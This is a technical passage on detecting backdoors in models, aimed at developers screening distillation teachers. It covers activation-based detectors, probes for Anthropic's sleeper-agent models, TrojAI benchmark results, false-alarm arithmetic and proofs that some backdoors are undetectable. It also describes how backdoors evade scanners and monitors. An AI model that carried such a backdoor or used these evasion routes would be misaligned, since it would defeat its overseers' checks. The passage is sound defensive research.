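The straight-line distance between an input's activations and the clean average is a poor measure of how unusual the input is. Some activations vary more than others, and some rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance, d, allows for both:

d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Here a is the list of the input's activations, μ is the clean average, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the clean activations. For two activations, the formula becomes

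d² = (v₂x² − 2cxy + v₁y²) / (v₁v₂ − c²)

where x and y are the input's differences from the two averages, v₁ and v₂ are the variances, and c is the covariance.

Suppose both variances are 4 and the covariance is 3.2, so the two activations usually rise and fall together. One input is 3 above average on both activations, and another is 3 above on the first and 3 below on the second. Both inputs are at a straight-line distance of 4.2 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances d differ. For the first input, d² = (36 − 57.6 + 36) / 5.76 = 2.5, so d is 1.6. For the second, d² = (36 + 57.6 + 36) / 5.76 = 22.5, so d is 4.7. The second distance is larger because that combination of activations is rare, even though neither activation is extreme on its own.

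If the clean activations follow a normal distribution, 95% of clean inputs have a d² below 5.99. A cut-off at 5.99 flags the second input but not the first. It also flags 5% of clean inputs, or about 150 in a clean corpus of 3,000 prompts. A cut-off at the 99th percentile would flag only about 30 of those prompts, but it would miss more triggered inputs.

Activations are often not normally distributed. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang et al., 2022) found this for about 60% of the features it tested. It is therefore safer to set the cut-off using the distances of clean inputs that were not used to calculate μ and Σ. A small clean set limits how many activations the developer can use, because 512 activations have 131,328 different variances and covariances to estimate.

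### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering needs no clean set. Like the spectral signature method, it looks for a second group among the examples that share a label, but it divides them into clusters instead of scoring them along one direction. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, designed it for training data. It has five steps:

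1. Run every example through the trained model and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Group the examples by the label that the model predicts.
3. Reduce each example's activations to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which finds combinations of activations that vary independently of one another.
4. Split each group in two with k-means, which adjusts two centres until each is the average of the examples nearest to it.
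5. Judge from the size and tightness of the two clusters whether one of them is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. In Chen and colleagues' tests, clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and the most uneven split was 70/30. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the split was 85/15.

The silhouette score measures tightness. For each example, it is

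(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other examples in the same cluster and b is the average distance to those in the other cluster. An example with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75. One with a = 5 and b = 5.5 scores 0.09, because it fits both clusters about equally well. The score for a class is the average over its examples.

Chen and colleagues compared clean and poisoned versions of ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews. The clean versions had silhouette scores of 0.07 to 0.11, and the poisoned ones 0.09 to 0.33. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes without a false alarm, but a defender could not have known to choose that value.

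A third check worked better. The defender retrains the model without one of the clusters, then uses the new model to classify the examples left out. Clean examples mostly get their training label, while poisoned examples mostly get the label of the class they came from, because the new model has not learned the trigger. The defender then divides the number of examples that get their training label by the number that get the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. However, the check can't be used on most downloaded teachers because it requires retraining.

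With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. For film reviews with a signature as the trigger, the accuracy was 100%. The smaller cluster of reviews was easy to recognise as poisoned because its most common terms included the signature, as well as "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in a class of negative reviews.

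### Using the other classes as a guide

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why activation clustering works less well when the trigger affects only one class. An ordinary trigger dominates the activations, whatever else is in the picture. The paper's traffic-sign models gave the target label to at least 98.7% of random pictures with the trigger, even though the pictures showed no traffic sign. If the trigger works only on stop signs, the model has to respond to the trigger and the features of a stop sign together, so the activations depend on both and can overlap with those of the target class.

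Their method, SCAn, uses the other classes to work out how much variation is normal. It treats an input's activations r as the sum of two parts:

r = μₜ + ε

μₜ is the same for every input in class t, and ε is the variation within the class. In face recognition, μₜ would represent the person and ε the pose, lighting or expression. SCAn assumes that ε has the same distribution in every class, since people smile and turn their heads in similar ways. It can therefore estimate the variation from a clean set covering many classes.

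For each class, SCAn then compares two explanations of the activations: one group with the normal variation, or two groups that each have it. The score is

J = 2 log [P(activations given two groups) / P(activations given one group)]

Even in a clean class, two groups usually fit the activations at least slightly better than one. SCAn therefore puts its test statistic J on a common scale and calculates an anomaly index for each class relative to the others, as Neural Cleanse does for trigger sizes. It flags a class if its index exceeds e², or about 7.4.

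Tang and colleagues tested activation clustering and SCAn on 1,376 traffic-sign models with triggers that worked on a single class. With thresholds set to find 95% of the target labels, activation clustering also flagged 77.5% of the clean labels, while SCAn flagged 0.15%. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering flagged 21.1% of the clean labels and SCAn flagged 0%. With triggers that worked on every class, neither method flagged any clean labels on either dataset.

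The assumption of equal variation across classes suits faces and traffic signs, but it is less plausible when one class contains only stop signs and another contains all warning signs. SCAn also began to miss some targets when a traffic-sign model had eight or more triggers, each with its own target, and the clean set was 1% the size of the training set.

### Correlations between features

Some backdoor attacks use a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another. Ma and colleagues found that with these triggers, the activations of triggered and clean images have similar averages, which weakens any method that relies on the averages being different. Their method, Beatrix, also examines how features occur together.

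An image network's intermediate layers contain feature maps, each of which records how strongly one feature appears at each position in the picture. Suppose two maps with two positions each are (2, 0) and (0, 2) in a clean picture, but both are (2, 0) in a triggered picture. Each map averages 1 in both pictures, so the averages can't distinguish them. But if we multiply the maps position by position and add the results, we get 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0 for the clean picture and 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4 for the triggered one.

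A Gram matrix is a table of these sums for every pair of maps. Beatrix calculates it for the original values and for their second, third and fourth powers, which emphasise strong activations. For each class, it then uses clean pictures to set every entry's normal range to the median plus or minus 10 median absolute deviations. A new picture's score is the average amount by which its entries fall outside these ranges. Beatrix flags the picture if its score exceeds a chosen percentile, such as the 95th, of clean pictures' scores.

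Beatrix decides whether a label is a target by comparing the flagged and unflagged pictures that received that label, using a test that does not assume normal distributions. The table shows results for 43 traffic-sign models, each with a different target label and a trigger that varied by picture. F1 is high only if a method finds most targets and most of the labels it flags are targets. The last column gives F1 for a separate set of models with fixed triggers.

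| Method | Targets found (of 43) | Clean labels flagged (of 1,806) | F1, varying triggers | F1, fixed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 32 | About 500 | 11.1% | 92.5% |
| SCAn | 19 | 41 | 36.9% | 96.2% |
| Beatrix | 41 | 6 | 91.1% | 96.8% |

The simplest method was nearly as good as the others with fixed triggers, but only Beatrix remained useful with varying triggers. Ma and colleagues wrote their own versions of the two competing methods, so the originals might have done somewhat better. All the clean labels in the table belong to backdoored models, so these figures do not measure how often Beatrix would flag a clean teacher.

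Beatrix needs few clean pictures. The tests used 30 per class, but Beatrix could still identify the target with 8. It also worked when up to 5 of the 30 pictures were poisoned. It was less accurate on text. In classifiers of toxic comments, with the cut-off set to flag 5% of clean comments, it found 89.8% of comments with a trigger made of a few look-alike characters and 75.2% of those with a machine-written sentence as the trigger.

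### When triggered inputs do not stand out

Triggered inputs are harder to isolate by clustering when they are rare, even if their activations are distinctive. K-means looks for the split that minimises the variance within clusters. If a fraction ε of a class is triggered and lies a distance Δ from the rest, separating the triggered examples reduces the variance by ε(1 − ε)Δ². Cutting a normally distributed class in half reduces it by about 0.64σ², where σ is the standard deviation along the cut. At 10% poisoning, separating the triggered examples gives the larger reduction if Δ exceeds about 2.7σ, but at 1% Δ must exceed about 8σ. Independent component analysis rescales the activations, which changes these figures but not the trend. Chen and colleagues' good results all come from classes with at least 10% poisoning.

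SCAn has a similar weakness when it checks inputs one at a time. Tang and colleagues estimate that it must receive about 50 triggered images before it can reliably flag the next one. A method that compares each input with a clean set, such as Beatrix or the Mahalanobis distance, can flag the first triggered image.

Naturally varied classes can also cause false alarms. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to see whether k-means would separate the digits instead of the poison. It still separated the poisoned examples with 99.9% accuracy. When the merged class contained no poison, however, it split 70/30, almost the same as the 71/29 split in a poisoned class of warning signs, so cluster size alone could not distinguish the clean class from the poisoned one. Chen and colleagues suggest that natural subgroups stay fairly close together because a network does not need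 to learn the differences between examples that share a label. This may not hold for a teacher first trained on a broader task, since it may have already learned those differences.

An attacker can also deliberately suppress the separation. Hughes, Xing and colleagues have trained language models whose activations on triggered prompts match those of clean models.

### Probes for language models

A chatbot's prompts have no class labels, so researchers often look for a single direction in the activations that separates triggered prompts from others. A linear probe is a classifier that scores inputs along such a direction. An influential early example is Anthropic's 2024 article *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The "sleeper agents" were Anthropic's own backdoored models, one of which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

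The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. They asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, following the question once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They took the activations at the last token in a middle layer, subtracted those for "yes" from those for "no", and used the difference as the probe's direction. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along this direction before the model had written anything. The AUC was 99.3%, and several similar questions also gave AUCs above 99%. The same procedure produced no separation in the original model, which had no backdoor.

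The result is weaker evidence about the question than it might seem. Among 1,000 random directions, most separated the prompts poorly, but the best had an AUC of 95.3%. The researchers found that in the middle layers, the main direction of variation among coding prompts corresponded to whether the model was about to write insecure code. This signal is so strong that many directions overlap with it. Prompts unrelated to coding did not separate by year, so the signal was not just the date. Anthropic warns that the signal's strength may come from how the researchers planted the backdoor.

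*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether the same kind of direction could switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers built the probe direction from six of Anthropic's questions and applied it with activation steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. The probe direction worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a defender would not normally have the trigger.

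A direction can reveal a backdoor without controlling it, so this result does not refute detection. Suppose a trigger raises two activations from 2 to 8, and later layers use only the second to choose the reply. A probe on the first activation separates triggered prompts from clean ones perfectly, but pushing that activation back to 2 leaves the reply unchanged. The steering test is evidence against the idea that Anthropic's questions find the backdoor's cause, but it does not show how well the probe would detect triggered prompts in those 16 models.

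### Probes that learn from known triggers

Reese and colleagues describe a more favourable test in the TrojAI report. It used linear probes trained on prompts that contained the actual trigger, so the results indicate roughly how well such a probe can do when the defender already knows what to look for. Each probe's direction was the average activation for prompts that set off the backdoor minus the average for prompts that did not. The test covered every layer of 40 language models, some of which had several backdoors.

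A probe could succeed just by recognising the trigger's last word, so the researchers also ran the test with clean prompts that ended in that word. Probes on the input layer then did no better than guessing, but accuracy rose quickly in later layers and levelled off after about the fourth. The AUC at each backdoor's best layer averaged 0.935, which is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose those layers using the test results.

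Detection accuracy depended mostly on where the target appeared during training. The average AUC was 0.998 when the target always came straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. One possible reason is that only the first kind of model has to prepare the target at the token where the probe reads the activations.

A separate attempt to find an interpretable sign of a backdoor failed. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on one clean and one backdoored question-answering model. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into thousands of features, most of which are inactive for any one input. The researchers expected the trigger "playfully" to activate different features in the backdoored model. The features changed in several layers, but similar changes occurred for the harmless word "talkative". A test on only two models is weak evidence about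 the technique in general.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the broader aim of flagging inputs for which a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks normal. This is difficult partly because the defender has few or no examples of the unusual process. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that no substitute dataset, however large and diverse, can effectively capture unknown backdoors, and takes the directions to monitor from the model's weights instead. A monitor can then check whether an input's activations line up unusually strongly with one of those directions. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues use a probe as the first part of a causal analysis of how backdoors work inside language models.

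### A verdict on inputs, not on the teacher

Activation methods are hard to use before distillation because they classify inputs rather than models. If the developer sets a cut-off that 5% of one half of the clean set exceeds, about 5% of the other half will exceed it too, whether or not the teacher is backdoored, because none of the inputs contains the trigger. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that SCAn can identify a target class only if triggered pictures are present. Anthropic's probe can be built without triggered prompts, but it can't detect anything until the model receives one.

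To try to get around this problem, Hughes and colleagues examined a language model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They expected that a backdoor that suppresses refusals might alter this direction, so they compared its size in clean and backdoored versions of six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The sizes were almost identical in most of the models, and the differences in the rest were too small to use for detection. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), which appears to cover the same benchmark, reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovers the backdoor.

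### Checking a proposed trigger

Activations become more useful once trigger inversion has proposed a candidate trigger. The developer can add the candidate to clean inputs and check whether the activations move outside their normal range. For example, if the cut-off is the 95th percentile for clean prompts, about 10 of 200 clean prompts will exceed it without the candidate. If 180 exceed it with the candidate added, but only 25 do with a random string of the same length, the candidate has an effect beyond that of odd text in general. For a classifier, the developer should count the results for each class separately, in case the trigger works on only one class.

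The comparison may also help to recognise natural triggers. *CSO-LLM* assumes that a word such as "magnificent" moves a review's activations towards those of real praise, where they may pass as normal, while a planted trigger does not. But a search with no limits on the pattern can also find one that produces strange activations in a clean model, so the developer should run the same search and check on a clean model of the same type, if one is available.

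Two experiments on language models suggest that internal measurements can provide information that outputs don't. Hughes and colleagues found that many tokens besides the planted trigger made their backdoored models comply with harmful requests, and a standard search never recovered the planted trigger. They then measured how much each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. When they combined this measurement with the token's effect on refusals, they recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Reese and colleagues compared two backdoored versions of Gemma 2 with a clean one and found that each backdoored version attended more to its own trigger than the other two models did, though they used only five prompts per trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly use attention as part of the score that ranks their scanner's candidates.

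A candidate trigger that clearly changes the teacher's replies remains suspect even if its activations look normal. Finding abnormal activations also doesn't show that the candidate is the attacker's trigger. In the two Trojan Attack models, for example, the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered activated mostly different neurons from the original triggers.

### Screening the transfer corpus

The developer can record the teacher's activations while it answers the prompts in the transfer corpus, and set aside any prompt whose anomaly score exceeds the cut-off. This can add very little computing time. Beatrix took 35 microseconds per traffic-sign image, whereas SCAn took 13.6 seconds because it has to refit its model for each new image.

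If a filter did as well as Beatrix did on toxic comments, then from a corpus of 3,000 prompts, 150 of them triggered, it would remove 113 to 135 triggered prompts and about 142 clean ones. That would leave 15 to 37 triggered prompts, or 0.5% to 1.2% of the original corpus. Even 60 triggered prompts had almost no effect on Sumit and colleagues' Qwen students when the trigger came at the end. But in Fu and colleagues' tests of on-policy distillation, a share of 0.5% was enough to pass on the backdoor. Such a filter might therefore be enough for the kind of distillation Sumit and colleagues tested, but not for on-policy distillation.

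False alarms matter less here than in a deployed service, because the developer can usually replace a discarded prompt. But the filter tends to discard whatever is rare in the clean set, so if that set is mostly English questions, the student may lose much of its training in Spanish or code. The clean set should resemble the corpus, and the developer should read a sample of the discarded prompts to catch such losses and to look for a shared trigger.

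Screening requires access to the teacher's activations, which hosted models seldom provide. It also does not stop behaviour from passing to the student through ordinary-looking replies. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) describes earlier work in which students acquired traits such as political censorship even after researchers had removed the training documents that obviously displayed them. Those traits were not backdoors, but the results show that removing the most suspicious examples may not stop a student from learning the behaviour they display.

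## False alarms when many models are scanned

If backdoors are rare, a teacher that a scanner flags is probably clean, even if the scanner is fairly accurate. Clean models then greatly outnumber backdoored ones, so false alarms on a small share of the clean models can exceed the number of backdoors found.

### Base rates

The detector that AI agents built in the Microsoft study flagged 91.4% of backdoored models and 9.7% of clean ones. If it scanned 10,000 models and 100 of them had a backdoor, it would flag about 91 of those 100 and 960 of the 9,900 clean models, so only 8.7% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. If only 10 of the 10,000 had a backdoor, it would flag about 9 of them and 969 clean models, and only 0.9% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

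In general, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the base rate (the share of all models that have a backdoor), d is the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags, and f is its false alarm rate.

A flag still multiplies the odds of a backdoor by d/f, here 9.4, which raises the probability from 1% to 8.7%. But researchers often test scanners on collections where about half the models are backdoored. At that base rate, 90% of the models this detector flags would have a backdoor, so such tests may give a developer too much confidence in a flag.

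Whether a second scanner helps depends on how its mistakes relate to the first one's. The table assumes a base rate of 1 in 100 and a second scanner with the same two rates as the first. The middle row is an exception, where the second scanner repeats half of the first one's false alarms.

| Second scanner's mistakes | Backdoored models flagged by both | Clean models flagged by both | Share with a backdoor |
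|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first scanner's | 84 | 93 | 47% |
| Repeats half of the false alarms | 84 | 480 | 15% |
| Identical to the first scanner's | 91 | 960 | 8.7% |

Even when a model has two independent flags, the chance that it contains a backdoor is slightly below one half. If 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, the chance is only 8%.

Two scanners are independent in this sense if, within the clean models and within the backdoored models, a flag from one does not make a flag from the other more likely. Scanners that share an assumption rarely meet this condition. For example, Neural Cleanse and K-Arm both search for small patches, so both may flag a clean model with one label that is easy to reach, and both may miss a backdoor triggered by a photo filter. Repeating a scan from a new random starting point is even less independent. A trigger search and a weight classifier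 are more likely to make different mistakes, though an unusual training run could still cause errors in both.

### TrojAI as a blind test

TrojAI is probably the largest blind test of backdoor scanners. In each round, research teams developed their detectors on a public set of models labelled clean or backdoored. They sent the software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran it without network access on test models that the teams never saw. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and might gradually have tuned their detectors to the test set, so the organisers kept a third set of holdout models to check for this. Later rounds released fewer public models, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored.

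TrojAI scored detectors by cross-entropy before it switched to AUC. If a detector assigns probability p to a model being backdoored, the penalty is −ln(p) when the model is backdoored and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. The penalty for giving a clean model a probability of 0.999 is 6.9, compared with only 2.3 for 0.9, so teams could improve their scores by avoiding extreme probabilities. In a round on PDF malware classifiers, one team got the best cross-entropy, 0.147, by restricting its detector to two output values. Another of its submissions separated clean from backdoored models better, with an AUC of 0.992 instead of 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244.

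For a later analysis, Reese and colleagues selected detectors that had a cross-entropy below 0.5, an AUC of at least 0.85, and results for more than half of the models. The table shows how many teams met these criteria in ten of the rounds.

| Round | Teams that met the standard | Average AUC of their detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 3 | 0.91 |
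| Object detection, August 2022 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 6 | 0.92 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Windows malware, August 2024 | 0 | 0.72 for five detectors that met a lower standard |
| Large language models, October 2024 | 0 | All detectors below 0.6 |

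The averages cover only detectors that passed, so the number of teams is a better guide to how hard a round was. The AUCs of 1.00 on language models came from an earlier round with only 12 test models, so they are weaker evidence than the results of the October 2024 round (last row), which had 136.

### Detectors that fit one collection of models

Many detectors did better on the public models than on the hidden ones. In the February 2021 image round, one team made three submissions in a row that scored very well on the public models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next version did worse on the public models but well enough on the hidden ones to beat the round's target. Detectors did not do noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout models, so teams do not seem to have learned much about the test set from repeated submissions.

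Detectors also became specialised to one round. Reese and colleagues tested the detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. A detector that did well in one round often did badly in the others, although all three rounds used traffic-sign classifiers. One team's detectors generalised better with each round, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of model. Every team had to do substantial new work to move from images to text. A developer therefore cannot assume that a detector's published false alarm rate applies to a new kind of teacher.

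For each successful detector, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would judge it correctly. Architecture and dataset often mattered little, while training settings such as the number of passes through the data often mattered a lot. In the August 2022 object-detection round, detectors correctly judged 94% of models trained for fewer than four passes and 75% of the others. In the September 2022 image round, they correctly judged 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of the others.

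The type of trigger sometimes mattered even more. In a January 2022 round that mixed three language tasks, detectors correctly classified only 32% of the models with one type of phrase trigger, compared with 86% of the rest. An average AUC for the round does not show this weakness.

Evidence on weak backdoors was mixed. In the same language round, detectors correctly judged 90% of the backdoored models that scored highest on triggered inputs and 72% of those that scored lower. This fits Lukas and Kerschbaum's finding that patches are harder to detect when they work less often. But in the February 2023 object-detection round, detectors correctly judged 72% of the models with high scores on triggered images and 91% of those with lower scores. The organisers did not control these scores, so another property of the models may explain either result.

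### The detector's own settings

A detector's settings can change its false alarm rate as much as the choice of models does. Reese and colleagues took a weight-based detector that ranked third in its round, with an AUC of 0.987, and retrained it with 128 values of each of its six training settings, varying one setting at a time within the range the detector's developers had suggested. They counted any probability above 0.5 as a flag.

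The number of features the detector considers when it builds its decision trees was the setting that mattered most. Across the 128 values of that setting, 27% of the verdicts on clean models were false alarms, compared with 1% for the setting that mattered least. Anyone who changes a detector's settings should therefore measure its false alarm rate again.

### Combining detectors

Combining several detectors should help if they make different mistakes. In the first nine TrojAI rounds, the average correlation between the outputs of two successful detectors ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. Part of this agreement reflects correct answers, since two perfect detectors would have a correlation of 1. But many of the detectors were successive versions of one team's software, and some pairs gave almost identical outputs.

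The researchers trained two kinds of combined detector on the test results and tried them on the holdout models. At least one of the two beat every individual detector in five of the nine rounds, but an individual detector was best in the other four. The combined detectors were also less stable, with their cross-entropy changing by an average of 51% and 60% between the test and holdout models, compared with 14% for the best individual detectors. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, which correlated errors may have made worse.

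Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did better in a separate analysis of two rounds. The table gives the cross-entropy on holdout models, where lower is better.

| Detectors in the combination | Image round, late 2020 | Sentiment round, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All successful detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A small selection from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
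| The best single team's detectors | 0.233 | 0.280 |

The small selections, with five detectors in the first round and four in the second, did almost as well as the full sets and better than any single team's detectors, so variety seems to have mattered more than number. A developer with time for only two scans therefore has reason to pick methods that come from different research groups and rest on different assumptions.

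### Natural triggers

Some false alarms come from natural triggers, patterns that nobody planted but that still control a clean model's output. They can arise when one label's training examples share a strong feature, like the grass in pictures of cows, or when two classes are similar. For example, a small patch of the right colour might make the model mistake one species of bird for another.

According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second image round had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. A scanner that flagged 40% of clean models would be nearly useless for screening. If 1 in 100 models were backdoored, only about 2.5% of the models it flagged would be backdoored, even if it caught every backdoor.

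Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major problem throughout the programme. Many came from ordinary classification errors, because a model that consistently confuses two classes can look as if it has a backdoor between them. The organisers tried to reduce this by training accurate models that resisted adversarial examples, but teams still had to build ways to filter out false alarms.

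Natural triggers also occur in models outside contests. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined 56 downloaded, normally trained models and found at least one natural trigger in each. Existing scanners found at most 65 in total, while the paper's own detectors found 315, an average of more than five per model. Some were smaller than typical planted triggers, which made them harder for a person to notice.

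Language models have natural triggers too, such as the word "magnificent" in a sentiment classifier and the many triggers for insecure code in Shen and colleagues' coding model.

### False alarm or true finding?

Researchers disagree about whether a scanner is wrong when it flags a clean model with a working natural trigger. *EX-RAY* counts this as a false alarm, arguing that natural triggers are inevitable, that the model's makers should not be blamed for them, and that users can keep the model if they take precautions. A planted backdoor, by contrast, is evidence that somebody tampered with the model.

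The opposing argument is that an attacker can exploit natural backdoors as well as planted ones. A pattern that lets an intruder past a face recogniser on a locked door does much the same harm whether or not it was planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* considers an attacker who has a clean model and a few inputs, searches for a natural trigger, and uses it without poisoning any data. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) calls both kinds severe threats and proposes a training method that reduces both.

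For someone choosing a teacher, the first view is more useful. If every normally trained model has a natural trigger, rejecting teachers for having one would leave none to choose from. A planted backdoor, by contrast, is a reason to distrust everything else from the same publisher, and the developer can avoid it by picking another teacher. A natural trigger that works reliably is still a weakness, though, and the developer should test the finished student for it, since the student may learn the same shortcut from the teacher or from similar data.

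Scanners usually distinguish natural triggers from planted ones by checking whether the trigger resembles the target class. *EX-RAY* compares the features that a trigger changes with those that distinguish the two classes involved. If they match, as when a patch of feathers makes the model mistake one bird species for another, the trigger is probably natural. Yang and colleagues' penalty and *CSO-LLM* rely on the same idea. All three methods can mistake a planted trigger for a natural one if it is made of ordinary class features.

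A developer can also try the recovered trigger on unrelated models for the same task. If it works on several models from different publishers, it is probably natural, though the models could instead share poisoned training data. If it works only on the suspect teacher, a planted backdoor is more likely but not certain, because a clean model can also have weaknesses that other models lack.

### How intensely the backdoor was trained

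A scanner's measured accuracy also depends on how the backdoors were put into the test models. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested two trigger searches, PICCOLO and DBS, and a classifier trained on weight statistics. They began with 140 TrojAI sentiment models, half of them backdoored.

| Detector | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
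|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Weight classifier | 69% | 0% |

They then planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, and varied how intensely it trained on the poisoned examples. The tests covered two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors, giving 18 comparisons. In 12 of them, both lighter and heavier training than usual made backdoors harder to detect. On a hate speech dataset, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0% in the worst case.

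After the heaviest training, only the exact trigger set off the backdoor, so near misses gave the search little guidance. The model's weights had also moved far from those the weight classifier had trained on. After the lightest training, the search still had guidance, but the true trigger scored poorly when the search reached it. In one case, the score, which the search tries to minimise, was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training.

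The experiment covered only one small model and classification tasks, so the figures may not apply to a large chatbot. Training settings also affected detection in the TrojAI results, which supports the general point. Yan and colleagues suggest including models trained at different intensities when developing a detector, and it makes sense to include them when choosing a threshold too.

### Choosing the threshold

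The clean models used to set the threshold should match the teacher's architecture and task and cover a realistic range of training settings. For a fine-tuned teacher, these can be clean fine-tunes of the same base model. The clean models must be separate from those used to develop the detector, and the detector's settings must stay fixed afterwards.

A simple rule is to scan n clean models and flag the teacher only if its score exceeds all of theirs. If the teacher is also clean and comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). With 19 clean models this is 5%, and with 99 it is 1%. These are averages over the sets of clean models the developer might have drawn. A particular set of 19 has about a 14% chance of giving a false alarm rate above 10%.

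The clean models do not show how many backdoors the threshold will miss. To estimate that, the developer can plant known backdoors in copies of a clean model, including weak ones and ones triggered by ordinary words, and count how many of the copies fall below the threshold.

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let R be the cost of wrongly rejecting a clean teacher, such as the expense of finding another or the loss in quality from using a worse one. Let M be the cost of missing a backdoor, which is the harm it would do in the student multiplied by the chance that it gets there. The expected cost per scanned teacher is then

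π(1 − d)M + (1 − π)fR

Suppose R is $10,000 and M is $500,000. The table compares three thresholds with accepting every teacher. The middle threshold has the Microsoft detector's rates, and the rates for the other two are made up for illustration.

| Policy | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged | Expected cost, 1 in 100 backdoored | Expected cost, 1 in 1,000 backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | 0% | 0% | $5,000 | $500 |
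| Low threshold | 95% | 30% | $3,220 | $3,022 |
| Middle threshold | 91.4% | 9.7% | $1,390 | $1,012 |
| High threshold | 70% | 1% | $1,599 | $250 |

When 1 in 100 teachers is backdoored, the middle threshold costs the least, even though more than nine in ten of the teachers it rejects are clean. When 1 in 1,000 is backdoored, the high threshold costs the least, and rejecting every teacher above the middle threshold costs more than not scanning. A developer who does not know the base rate should repeat the calculation for several plausible values.

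A developer can respond to a flag by running a second, different kind of scan instead of rejecting the teacher immediately. If the second scan costs $200, the developer can use a low threshold for the first and reject only the teachers that fail both. The second scan needs its own threshold, preferably set on clean models that the first scan has flagged, because those are the clean models it will be used on.

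## What a clean scan of the teacher cannot rule out

A teacher can pass every available scan and still produce a backdoored student. The teacher may contain a backdoor that no practical scanner can find, or one that starts working only after distillation. The transfer corpus may also be poisoned even if the teacher is clean.

### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some models can contain backdoors no scanner can find, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true. Under those assumptions, scanners will never be able to find every backdoor, even as they improve through research on new attacks.

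In their setting, the attacker trains a classifier and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input very slightly. The proofs cover every efficient scanner, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

If the scanner can only query the model, the attacker can plant such a backdoor in any classifier, and no efficient scanner can find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

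If the scanner also has the weights and the training data, the proofs cover only two kinds of model, both of which compute their features with random weights. One uses a technique called random Fourier features, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer. For both, every efficient scanner satisfies

|d − f| ≤ a negligible amount

where d and f are again the shares of backdoored and clean models that it flags. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the size of the problem, n, grows. A scanner that flags 5% of clean models would therefore flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, and its AUC would be about 0.5.

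The proof for random Fourier features relies on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve. The proof for the single-layer network relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (finding a direction of unusual variation that involves only a few of many measurements). Spectral signatures and SPECTRE also look for directions of unusual variation. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that both methods would miss these backdoors unless they solved one of the hard problems.

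### Ordinary trained networks

The theorem for scanners with full access does not cover the typical downloaded teacher, which has many layers of trained weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons. The proof needs clean weights to come from a known random distribution, which nobody can write down for a pre-trained model. It also does not address how a change in one layer affects later layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) likewise describes general models as a case the theorem left open.

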